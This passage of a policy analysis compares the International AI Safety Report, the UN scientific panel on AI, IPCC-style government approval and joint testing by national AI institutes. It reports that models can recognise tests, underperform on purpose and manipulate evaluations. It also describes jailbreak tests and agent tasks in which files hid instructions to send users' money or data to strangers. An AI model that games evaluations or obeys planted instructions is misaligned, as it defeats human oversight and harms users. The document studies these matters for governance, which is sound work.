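At the start, Britain alone set the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control. Bengio, the chair, still has ultimate responsibility, but he and his colleagues say the writing team of more than 30 people jointly has full discretion over the content. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a complete draft then goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition,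 so the main developers could comment on an assessment of their own products but not veto any of it.

The advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Nominees give only technical feedback. For the 2024 interim version they could also record dissent, and Ireland's representative objected that the tone was too negative. The 2026 list includes China but not the United States, so the Safety Report falls short of the minimum standard of inclusiveness that Pouget and colleagues set for its successor.

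The first edition was limited to published sources that its writers judged to be of high quality. These included papers without peer review, but there was no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data. The 2026 edition likewise draws on evidence published before December 2025. Even an institute that runs the secretariat therefore has no official way to get its confidential results into the text. It can, however, contribute knowledgeable staff. Pouget and colleagues called the British secretariat a significant boon to the first edition and thought the UN would struggle to build anything similar.

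An interim version appeared in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. An interim update in October 2025 argued that the field was moving "far too fast" for a single annual report to keep up, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's article on the launch of the 2026 edition. That edition runs to 220 pages and, partly to complement the UN Panel, omits bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The resulting division of subjects is much the same as in the 2024 plan, though it was apparently made without a memorandum.

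### Who will run it after 2026

Pouget and colleagues wanted Britain to keep the process going until another host was ready. In early 2025, Britain and the participating countries committed to maintaining the secretariat until a permanent international institution exists, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025). It seems no one has publicly announced who will host or pay for editions after 2026. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promised to keep supporting international partnerships and the British institute but didn't mention a third edition.

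None of this means the Safety Report is about to end, but the British commitment is vague about what would end it. A future government looking to save money could argue that the UN Panel is the long-awaited permanent institution, even though it covers far more subjects in far less detail. If Britain withdrew on those grounds and the General Assembly then decided not to continue the UN Panel, neither the report nor the Panel would provide a regular international assessment of frontier risks.

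The summits where governments discuss the Safety Report have a similar weakness. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that countries have agreed to host summits through 2028, but that the series still has informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat. It calls for a more durable secretariat. Bengio and two members of the Safety Report's secretariat at Mila are co-authors, so the people who run the Safety Report clearly know about the problem. But the recommendation is for the summits, and a permanent summit secretariat would not necessarily take on a scientific report.

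### The UN chose scientists anyway

The General Assembly did not follow the plan. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to focus on involving governments. They warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and still not bring political legitimacy.

The UN already had one body roughly of this kind, its committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply data and review the committee's drafts, but they don't approve its reports. The authors thought this worked because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee, and they expected it to work less well for AI. The UN Panel resembles UNSCEAR much more than it does the IPCC.

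As a result, independent scientists now write both reports, although the 2024 plan assigned them only one. Nobody is writing the intergovernmental report that was supposed to win political acceptance.

The warning about dilution has partly come true, since frontier risks share fewer than 50 pages with six other domains. But the paper's prediction about speed was wrong. It said a UN report might take several years, and the UN Panel published one within four months of its first meeting. When the Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident appeared in September, the latest full edition of the Safety Report was already more than seven months old. The prediction was based on the assumption that governments would help write the UN's report, and a UN body can evidently work fast when government delegates don't take part.

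Speed alone is therefore no longer a good reason for a separate report, but depth still is. The Safety Report's writers work only on frontier AI, while the UN Panel's members have to divide their time. The UN Panel could set up its own group on frontier risks, with specialist staff, which would make the Safety Report easier to replace. Until it does, closing the Safety Report would lose expertise that the UN has not built up.

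Bengio leads both efforts, which links them more closely than the proposal to share experts called for. This makes coordination easy, because the UN Panel's co-chair knows the technical report as well as anyone. But it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them. A government that thinks Bengio worries too much about AI can't turn to the other report for a fully independent second opinion. Ressa and the other 38 members are a real check on him at the UN, but anyone who wants to dismiss both reports together can easily point to the overlap.

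### How each report treats models that recognise tests

Both 2026 reports cover AI models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues list it among the main developments since January 2025, along with models' exploitation of loopholes in evaluations. In their section on loss of control, they include it in the growing experimental evidence that models can deceive, and cite three sources for models' ability to distinguish testing from deployment. They also cite one of these sources for Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so the evidence comes partly from a developer.

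The rest of that section explains why test recognition matters. It describes how a model can acquire a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had passed every test in training, but it had learned to reach the location rather than to collect the coin. A model that can also tell when it is being tested might hide such a fault. The section then covers possible remedies, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and lists what researchers still don't know.

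The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI briefly discusses models' ability to recognize when they are being tested in four places. The fullest passage, at three sentences, introduces the term "evaluation awareness". It does not rely on the Safety Report but directly cites a paper on evaluation awareness by Needham and colleagues and one on deliberate underperformance by van der Weij and colleagues. A later passage warns, without citing a source, that models may manipulate the tests meant to assess them. The UN's report is enough for an official who needs to know that a good test result can mislead, but an official who has to decide what evidence to demand from a developer would learn more from the Safety Report.

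Having two reports could also cause confusion. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that halting the OpenAI incident was no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents today. The incident happened between the two publications, which explains part of the change.

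The Safety Report and the UN Panel's brief define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The brief's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The OpenAI incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people did stop it, but it arguably meets the brief's. An adviser comparing the two documents could easily mistake the change of definition for a change in the science, even though Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other. A shared glossary would prevent this, and the two teams could agree on one without agreeing on findings or publication dates.

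## The case for governments helping to write and approve the report

Governments cannot change the text of either of the two existing assessments of AI. Supporters of a more intergovernmental model think this makes both reports too easy to ignore, because a government can object that it wasn't consulted. A government would find it awkward to dispute a summary's facts in the next negotiation if its delegates had argued over that summary for a week and then agreed to it.

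In their 2024 plan, Pouget and colleagues first recommended that scientists and policymakers create the UN's report together, because the UN is better than other organisations at bringing governments together. They valued the negotiations as well as the text, since the officials who take part also work on AI policy at home and in other international bodies. They accepted that such a report would be slow and less independent, because their plan left frontier risks to a separate report.

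The precedent is the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summary of every report. Its former chair Rajendra Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents" (quoted in De Pryck, *Governmental Approval*). De Pryck, who teaches at the University of Geneva and has observed the IPCC's meetings, writes that people generally expect governments not to question an approved summary in other negotiations.

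### What developing countries asked for in 2025

Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 (G77) and China, wanted something similar for the UN Panel. Oweke was the bloc's lead negotiator, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*.

The G77 asked for "a governance model akin to the IPCC" in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* of 19 February 2025. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would carry out the assessment in working groups. The bloc also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing. That would have given the panel a way to ask an institute for a test, which it now lacks. In a statement of 14 March 2025, the G77 repeated the plan and rejected a selection committee for experts. Neither statement mentions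 line-by-line approval, though the IPCC's model includes it.

Oweke's later account is milder. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, he writes that the bloc argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for more say in nominating experts. He adds that the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The bloc may have scaled down its demands during eight months of talks, or he may be understating them. He was a party to the dispute, and northern diplomats might describe it differently.

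The G77 lost most of the argument. Its statement of 26 August 2025, made when it joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. Yet its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 12 February welcomed the Secretary-General's choice of members. Governments can evidently accept a panel they don't control. They will find it harder to accept inconvenient findings, and this is where supporters of government approval expect the approval process to help.

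### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) last amended in October 2013, governments take part at almost every stage:

1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. Government delegates then decide whether to have a report at all and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected bureau of each working group chooses among them, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions.
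3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft. Each government sends a single set of comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
5. The authors revise the full report and its summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the summary once more in writing, then meet to approve it line by line.

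Some governments try to influence the message from the first step, the outline. De Pryck describes attempts to keep out terms such as "fossil fuel", although an outline still leaves authors a lot of freedom.

The approval session usually takes a week, or two weeks online. The authors sit on a podium while delegates work through the text. When delegates can't agree on a sentence, the chair may send it to an informal huddle in the corridor or to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If a few delegations still object, the summary or the minutes can record their disagreement. If many do, delegates may agree to delete the sentence.

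Delegates generally can't change a sentence without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to leave. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from it. When the authors threatened to resign, he said, delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

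Governments accept the full report rather than approving it line by line. According to a fact sheet by the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced. The IPCC uses "adoption" only for section-by-section agreement on the longer part of a synthesis report. After acceptance, authors may change the chapters only to make minor edits or to match the approved summary. A late compromise among delegates over the summary can therefore lead to edits in the scientific chapters.

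### How the biodiversity platform differs

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a similar structure but looser rules. According to Pouget and colleagues, member states help set the scope and approve the summary, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES forms working groups when it needs them and dissolves them afterwards. Its authors draw on indigenous and local knowledge and on "grey literature", such as government and nonprofit reports that haven't been peer reviewed, if they judge it relevant and credible.

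The contrast is one of degree, because IPCC authors may also use selected work that hasn't been peer reviewed. This matters for AI because institutes and developers publish many test reports without peer review. IPCC authors may also use unpublished material, but only if reviewers can see it. For a confidential test of a frontier model, that could mean showing the results to reviewers from rival governments, which few developers would allow.

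Pouget and colleagues write that the looser approach made IPBES's work less consistent and less relevant to policy. They also write that a 2019 review suggested that IPBES do more to inform policy, so government approval evidently doesn't guarantee influence.

### What changes between the draft and the approved text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts for all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%, between the draft governments received and the version they approved. Half became more readable, on a standard measure based on word and sentence length.

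The team then classified all 886 changes to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. The authors made 598 of these, about two thirds, while revising the draft before the approval session, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The 288 changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, fuller examples and slight changes in emphasis.

Politically sensitive passages fared worse. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures and ten figure panels that grouped countries by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. According to De Pryck, some of its authors complained that it had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

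Word counts are a poor measure of strength, since a longer sentence may well be a weaker one. The researchers were also studying a process they knew from the inside. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group behind the summary they examined most closely, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The comparison also starts with the draft sent to governments, so it can't show anything that authors softened earlier. De Pryck notes that authors sometimes censor themselves when they expect a government to object.

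For this reason, critics accuse the IPCC of excessive caution. In its early years, according to De Pryck, Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried to keep attention on the remaining uncertainties. More recently, Finland wanted a synthesis summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't appear, according to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

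But findings can survive opposition from powerful countries. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the carbon budget, the idea that warming rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, so that any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, this was the last part of the summary that governments approved. The scientists had expected trouble and had made sure they could back up each sentence of the underlying chapter. Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. In these cases at least, governments accepted a finding about the planet in a longer form, but cut material that sorted countries into groups or assigned blame.

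### Whether governments use what they approve

The IPCC has influenced policy. Its fifth assessment gets credit for informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff over the next reports. The sixth fed into the agreement's first five-yearly review of progress, the global stocktake, which ended in 2023. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors and co-chairs took part in the stocktake's workshops and pushed back on countries' arguments. Campaigners also use the approved summaries as evidence in court, De Pryck writes.

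Governments have distanced themselves from a report even after approving it. When the IPCC approved its special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States had the minutes record that approving the report did not mean endorsing all its findings. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report at a UN climate summit. Politicians may also not know what their own government has approved. Britain takes part in IPCC approval, yet its parliamentarians underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

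It is hard to tell how much of the IPCC's influence comes from governments approving its reports, because it also had decades of work behind it and thousands of volunteer scientists. There is no way to know how the Paris negotiations would have gone with an unapproved report. It is plausible that taking part in a report leads governments to accept it, and many participants believe this, but the evidence is limited to individual cases and testimony.

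### The dispute over the next IPCC cycle

Governments also decide when the IPCC publishes, and since 2024 they have failed to agree on this. In each earlier cycle, they took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still has no agreed dates for its three main reports. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on the timetable, and they couldn't agree on a budget either, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

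Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December the IPCC's member governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7) until March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading". He said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

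Governments have spent nearly three years arguing over when to finish the three IPCC reports. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three in time for the second global stocktake, which ends in late 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want longer, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, which would complete the last report between September 2028 and July 2029, a difference of ten months.

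Some of the arguments for delay are reasonable. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact person for the IPCC, argues that researchers in developing countries need more time to carry out and publish studies that the reports could use. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries instead blamed the delay on governments with "entrenched interests", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some concerns about inclusivity were legitimate.

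The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the report could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have now got one without persuading the others. Debate about government approval usually concerns control over a report's wording, but control over its schedule may matter just as much.

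### How far this carries over to AI

An IPCC assessment takes years, but its approval session takes only about a week, so a UN panel on AI could in principle hold one every year for a short summary. The rounds of comment are a bigger obstacle. Three eight-week rounds and a week of approval take 25 weeks, or about 5.75 months, not counting the time for writing and revision. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow in that time by a factor of between $2^{5.75/7} \approx 1.8$ and $2^{5.75/4} \approx 2.7$.

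The G77 wanted the IPCC's structure with annual reports and quarterly digests, a pace the IPCC has never attempted. The IPCC can shorten its review periods if governments agree, and it has a quicker type of publication, the technical paper. Experts and governments get at least four weeks to comment on a technical paper, and governments get at least four more for a final review. The authors then finish it in consultation with the bureau, without needing a plenary's approval. But these papers may use only material from existing IPCC reports. The UN Panel could not have published its September brief under that rule, because no earlier report had covered the OpenAI incident.

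Governments would also have a direct stake in the companies under assessment. A finding about one AI model may concern a single firm that a delegate's government hosts, buys from or partly owns, whereas a sentence about fossil fuels rarely singles out one country because they matter to many economies. The White House has already intervened over the British institute's access to new models, and it could use a seat in an approval session to contest what a summary said about those models.

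Most other delegations would struggle to argue back. Pouget and colleagues point out that approval requires significant investment and expertise from participating states, and De Pryck finds that a small group of countries dominates the discussions even on climate. Giving every country the same formal rights could therefore strengthen the few countries with the most to protect.

Pouget and colleagues themselves warned that the IPCC model might be too ambitious for AI, since similar efforts have not gained as much traction. Government approval seems more workable for subjects such as schools or farming, where a finding is less likely to concern one company's latest model. For frontier risks, written comments seem better than approval. In the summary that Mach and colleagues studied most closely, authors made two thirds of the changes before delegates met, mostly to improve the text. The UN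 Panel could send a draft to every government, allow four weeks for comments and publish its replies. Governments would probably feel less bound by the result than by a text they had approved, but it is unclear how much less.

### One sentence in an approval session

Suppose delegates are considering a finding about AI and cyberattacks. The chapter behind it reports that several AI agents made ten attempts to attack simulated company networks that nobody was defending, and broke in without human help in eight of them. The authors propose this sentence for the summary: "AI agents can now break into company networks without human help."

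| Words | What a delegate might want | What the authors could answer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents" | "Some AI agents", because the tests covered only a few | Agree |
| "can now" | "may in future be able to" | Refuse, because the agents have already done it, but offer "in tests" |
| "company networks" | "simulated company networks", with a note that nobody was defending them | Agree, because the original claimed too much |
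| "without human help" | Deletion, because people set up the tests | Refuse, but explain in the chapter who chose the targets and started the agents |
| The whole sentence | Deletion, because cyberattacks are a military matter | Reply that criminals carry them out too |

The delegates might revise the sentence to read, "In tests, some AI agents broke into simulated company networks without human help in eight of ten attempts, with no active defenders present." This version is about twice as long as the original and reads as if a committee wrote it, but it is more accurate.

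A delegation that wanted to protect a company would probably push for vaguer wording, such as "Some AI systems may assist with certain aspects of cyber operations." The scientists couldn't call this false. An approved summary has to be consistent with the full report, but that rule protects against distortion better than vagueness, because a vague sentence is consistent with almost anything. The scientists would have to argue that the new wording leaves out what an official most needs to know, which is that the agents worked alone.

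If that failed, they could offer to keep their sentence and record the objection in a footnote. De Pryck says delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary, and a government might be especially reluctant to appear in a footnote disputing a finding about one of its companies. But if enough delegations wanted the sentence removed, the authors could only threaten to resign. The finding would remain in the chapter, but officials who read only the summary would not see it.

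## The case for national institutes gathering the evidence and the UN assembling it

Testing whether AI agents can break into company networks requires building simulated networks, running the agents and examining what they did. This has to happen before delegates can debate how a UN assessment should describe the results. The UN has no laboratory for such tests. Supporters of a division of labour think it shouldn't build one, because a few national institutes already have the staff and equipment. National bodies would do the testing and report in a format that the UN sets, and the UN would compile the results into one global account.

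Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, a former research lead for the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, describes such an arrangement in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She sorts the UN's methods of monitoring risk by who collects the data and who analyses them. The UN can collect and analyse the data itself, or a national body can do so for its own country and send the UN its findings. National reporting costs the UN less, and she says standards institutes, AI risk institutes and AI ministries could do it. She doesn't think the UN has to choose one method. She expected the UN Panel to start with its own global assessment, as it did, and suggested that it add national reporting over time.

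The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, published after the first Global Dialogue, makes a related argument. It calls for a "federated network" of institutes modelled on the internet, which works through shared standards without a single authority in charge. It argues that governments have created enough organisations and should now get the existing ones to use the same reporting standards and exchange their methods.

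### Epidemics, aircraft and reactors

Fournier-Tombs gives three precedents. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks through national reporting, the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a risk-assessment tool for organisations and national regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses countries' own assessments of nuclear risk. In such arrangements, the UN body supplies a framework for governments to fill in, then combines their answers and may ask for more data.

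National bodies know their own laws and how people in their country live, and a government that has done its own assessment may feel more responsible for acting on it. But the reports vary in quality between countries, and some arrive late or incomplete. Fournier-Tombs thinks the method needs strong central oversight, because countries that apply it differently produce data that are hard to combine.

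The precedents fit AI only partly. She says the UN organises this kind of reporting where an international agreement requires countries to monitor a risk. Resolution 79/325 imposes no such duty, so the UN Panel would depend on voluntary reporting.

National reporting is also harder to apply to AI because a frontier model comes from one country and people use it in almost all of them. A health ministry, by contrast, reports on outbreaks inside its borders, and a nuclear regulator on the reactors it oversees. Kenyans are best placed to find out how criminals in Kenya use AI to defraud people, so national reports would be a good way to learn about harm of that kind. Using them to learn what the models themselves can do would be wasteful, since nearly 200 governments would be describing the same few systems, most without access to them. The UN would therefore need a format that combines reports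 of local harm from every country with technical test results from the few institutes able to produce them.

### The Network from San Francisco to Seoul

The UN would not have to organise the testers from scratch. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed its founding statement and were potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

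The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They planned to run joint tests, share results of their own evaluations "as appropriate", work out common ways to interpret tests, and give countries at all levels of development access to information and tools. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the Network's other early interest.

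After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. That focus would suit a division of labour in which the institutes supply measurements and others decide what they mean for policy.

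But the members are government agencies with governments' interests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, stated two months later that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. It also promised to support the highest standards of measurement. These aims may usually be compatible, but a UN compiler could not assume that they always are.

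### Large and small members

The British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover more than one year, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the British institute is clearly larger and better funded.

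Access to models is even more unequal. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days later. Eight of the ten members would have had no tests of their own to give a UN compiler that week.

In their joint exercises, the members have divided the work according to what each can do. Singapore ran the main multilingual tests on its own equipment, and institutes elsewhere translated the questions and judged the answers. This is sensible, but a result published in the name of nine governments may come from tests that only one of them ran.

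### Three testers and one model

The first joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed how easily test results diverge. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). One had school mathematics problems and another had reading-comprehension questions, some of them unanswerable. The teams wanted to learn how to test a model together. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they knew both benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

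| Institute | Mathematics, first result (%) | Mathematics, after joint checking (%) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams had given the model eight worked mathematics examples and had it reason step by step. They exchanged code and records of the model's answers to find out why the scores still differed. The scores differed because the teams had set different limits on answer length and their software picked out the final number in different ways. After they corrected for this, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

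The reading scores differed because the teams made different choices. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. None of these scores is wrong, but someone at the UN who received only the numbers in the table could not have known that the mathematics gap came from a technical mismatch and the reading gap from a decision about how much effort to put into prompting the model.

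The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. The institute's worked examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

The second exercise finished in February 2025. Nine members took part, all except the United States, and Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large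 and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A third model graded the replies, and people who knew the language graded them again.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, and the models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. When Japan ran its own tests, jailbreaks and similar attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

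The AI judge was less reliable than its overall agreement with people suggests. In one Japanese test of 400 replies, it disagreed with people about whether a reply was acceptable in only 40 cases, or 10%. But all 40 were among the 81 replies that people had found unacceptable, so the judge missed about half of what the test was meant to catch. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable replies. An institute that reported "90% agreement with human graders" would be accurate but would badly mislead the UN.

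Annotators also disagreed with each other. English and French replies to a question about a rogue agent disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the reply gave usable instructions. When a model accidentally repeated a secret password, the Chinese annotator counted the attack as a success and the English one did not. Canada's Cantonese team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired. A common form could record which country's law a tester applied, but it could not make the answers the same.

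These disputes were in the minority, as more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote. Kenya's institute also reported the sort of finding that supporters of national testing hope for: replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In one case the AI judge failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

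### Fraud, leaks and hacking

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. The same nine members took part, and the Network published the first results alongside its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

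Singapore led the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave each of two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which covered phishing, impersonation and similar schemes.

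One model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23%. In the earlier exercise with chatbots, pass rates had reached about 99% in some categories. The agents had to be competent as well as safe to pass, so an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. A government would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 46% pass rate that the model behaved dangerously in the other 54% of tasks.

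The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, the margin of error from chance alone is roughly eight percentage points either way. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once. Judge models' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, which was more than in the chatbot exercise.

Britain led the half on hacking, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two other models 40 professional-level tasks and 79 much easier ones from another benchmark, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, which is encouraging after the first exercise. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost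 no extra successes. Institutes may therefore not have to standardise everything. But more capable models may well make better use of extra tokens, so this result could soon be out of date.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that higher temperatures hurt the performance of "Model E" and left "Model F" unaffected. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's official summary, says the reverse. The summary is probably wrong, since the full report gives the detailed results, and a UN compiler working from summaries would have copied the error.

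In all three exercises, the members mainly wanted to improve their methods and treated the results as secondary. None of the tests needed access to an unreleased frontier model, and in the second and third exercises the members did not disclose which model got which score. So the exercises show that institutes can work together, but they gave the UN Panel very little to report about the risks of a particular system.

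### A worked example of two honest scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next.

The first institute allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 30%. The second allows five and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. The chance of at least one success in five is

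$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83,$$

so it reports about 83%. Neither has made a mistake. The lower score tells an employer how often the agent can do a job at the first try, and the higher one tells a bank what a criminal with some patience could achieve. Their average, 56.5%, tells nobody anything.

The two results can still be combined if the second institute kept a record of every attempt. About 150 of its 500 attempts succeeded, which gives a success rate of 30%, the first institute's measure. Someone with only the headline score could calculate that rate only by knowing how many attempts there were and assuming that every task was equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. In the third exercise, one model solved 49% of the easier hacking tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 57%, so the reported score would have depended heavily on the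 number of attempts.

### What the members agreed in July 2026

The members' first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), deals with many of these problems. Much of it builds on existing American guidance. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the joint guidance is dated 24 July and is intended for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

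Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. The ability to find a known type of flaw in a piece of software is a better target than "cyber risk", which is too vague. The narrower target also limits what anyone can later claim from the score. Evaluators should then check that the benchmark measures that ability and is neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models.

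To keep results comparable, the members say everyone should use the same marking criteria and graders. The prompts and settings used to obtain the answers may differ when the aim is to find out the best each model can do, because wording that suits one model may confuse another. By this standard, the American reading score in the first exercise was legitimate, as long as readers knew how much effort had gone into it.

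Capability elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by trying different instructions or having the model reason for longer. Too little effort makes a capable model look weak. But if an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until the model does well on particular questions, the result shows only that it can do well on those questions. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into separate groups, with perhaps two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final test, so a single task would move the score by about 8 to 12.5 percentage points. The members call this split a rule of thumb, but it seems poorly suited to small benchmarks.

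Evaluators should also keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and how the judge graded them, and record the model's version, the settings and the version of the testing code. They should note whether the model's safeguards were on and which company's servers ran it, because providers sometimes serve a weaker form of a model under the same name.

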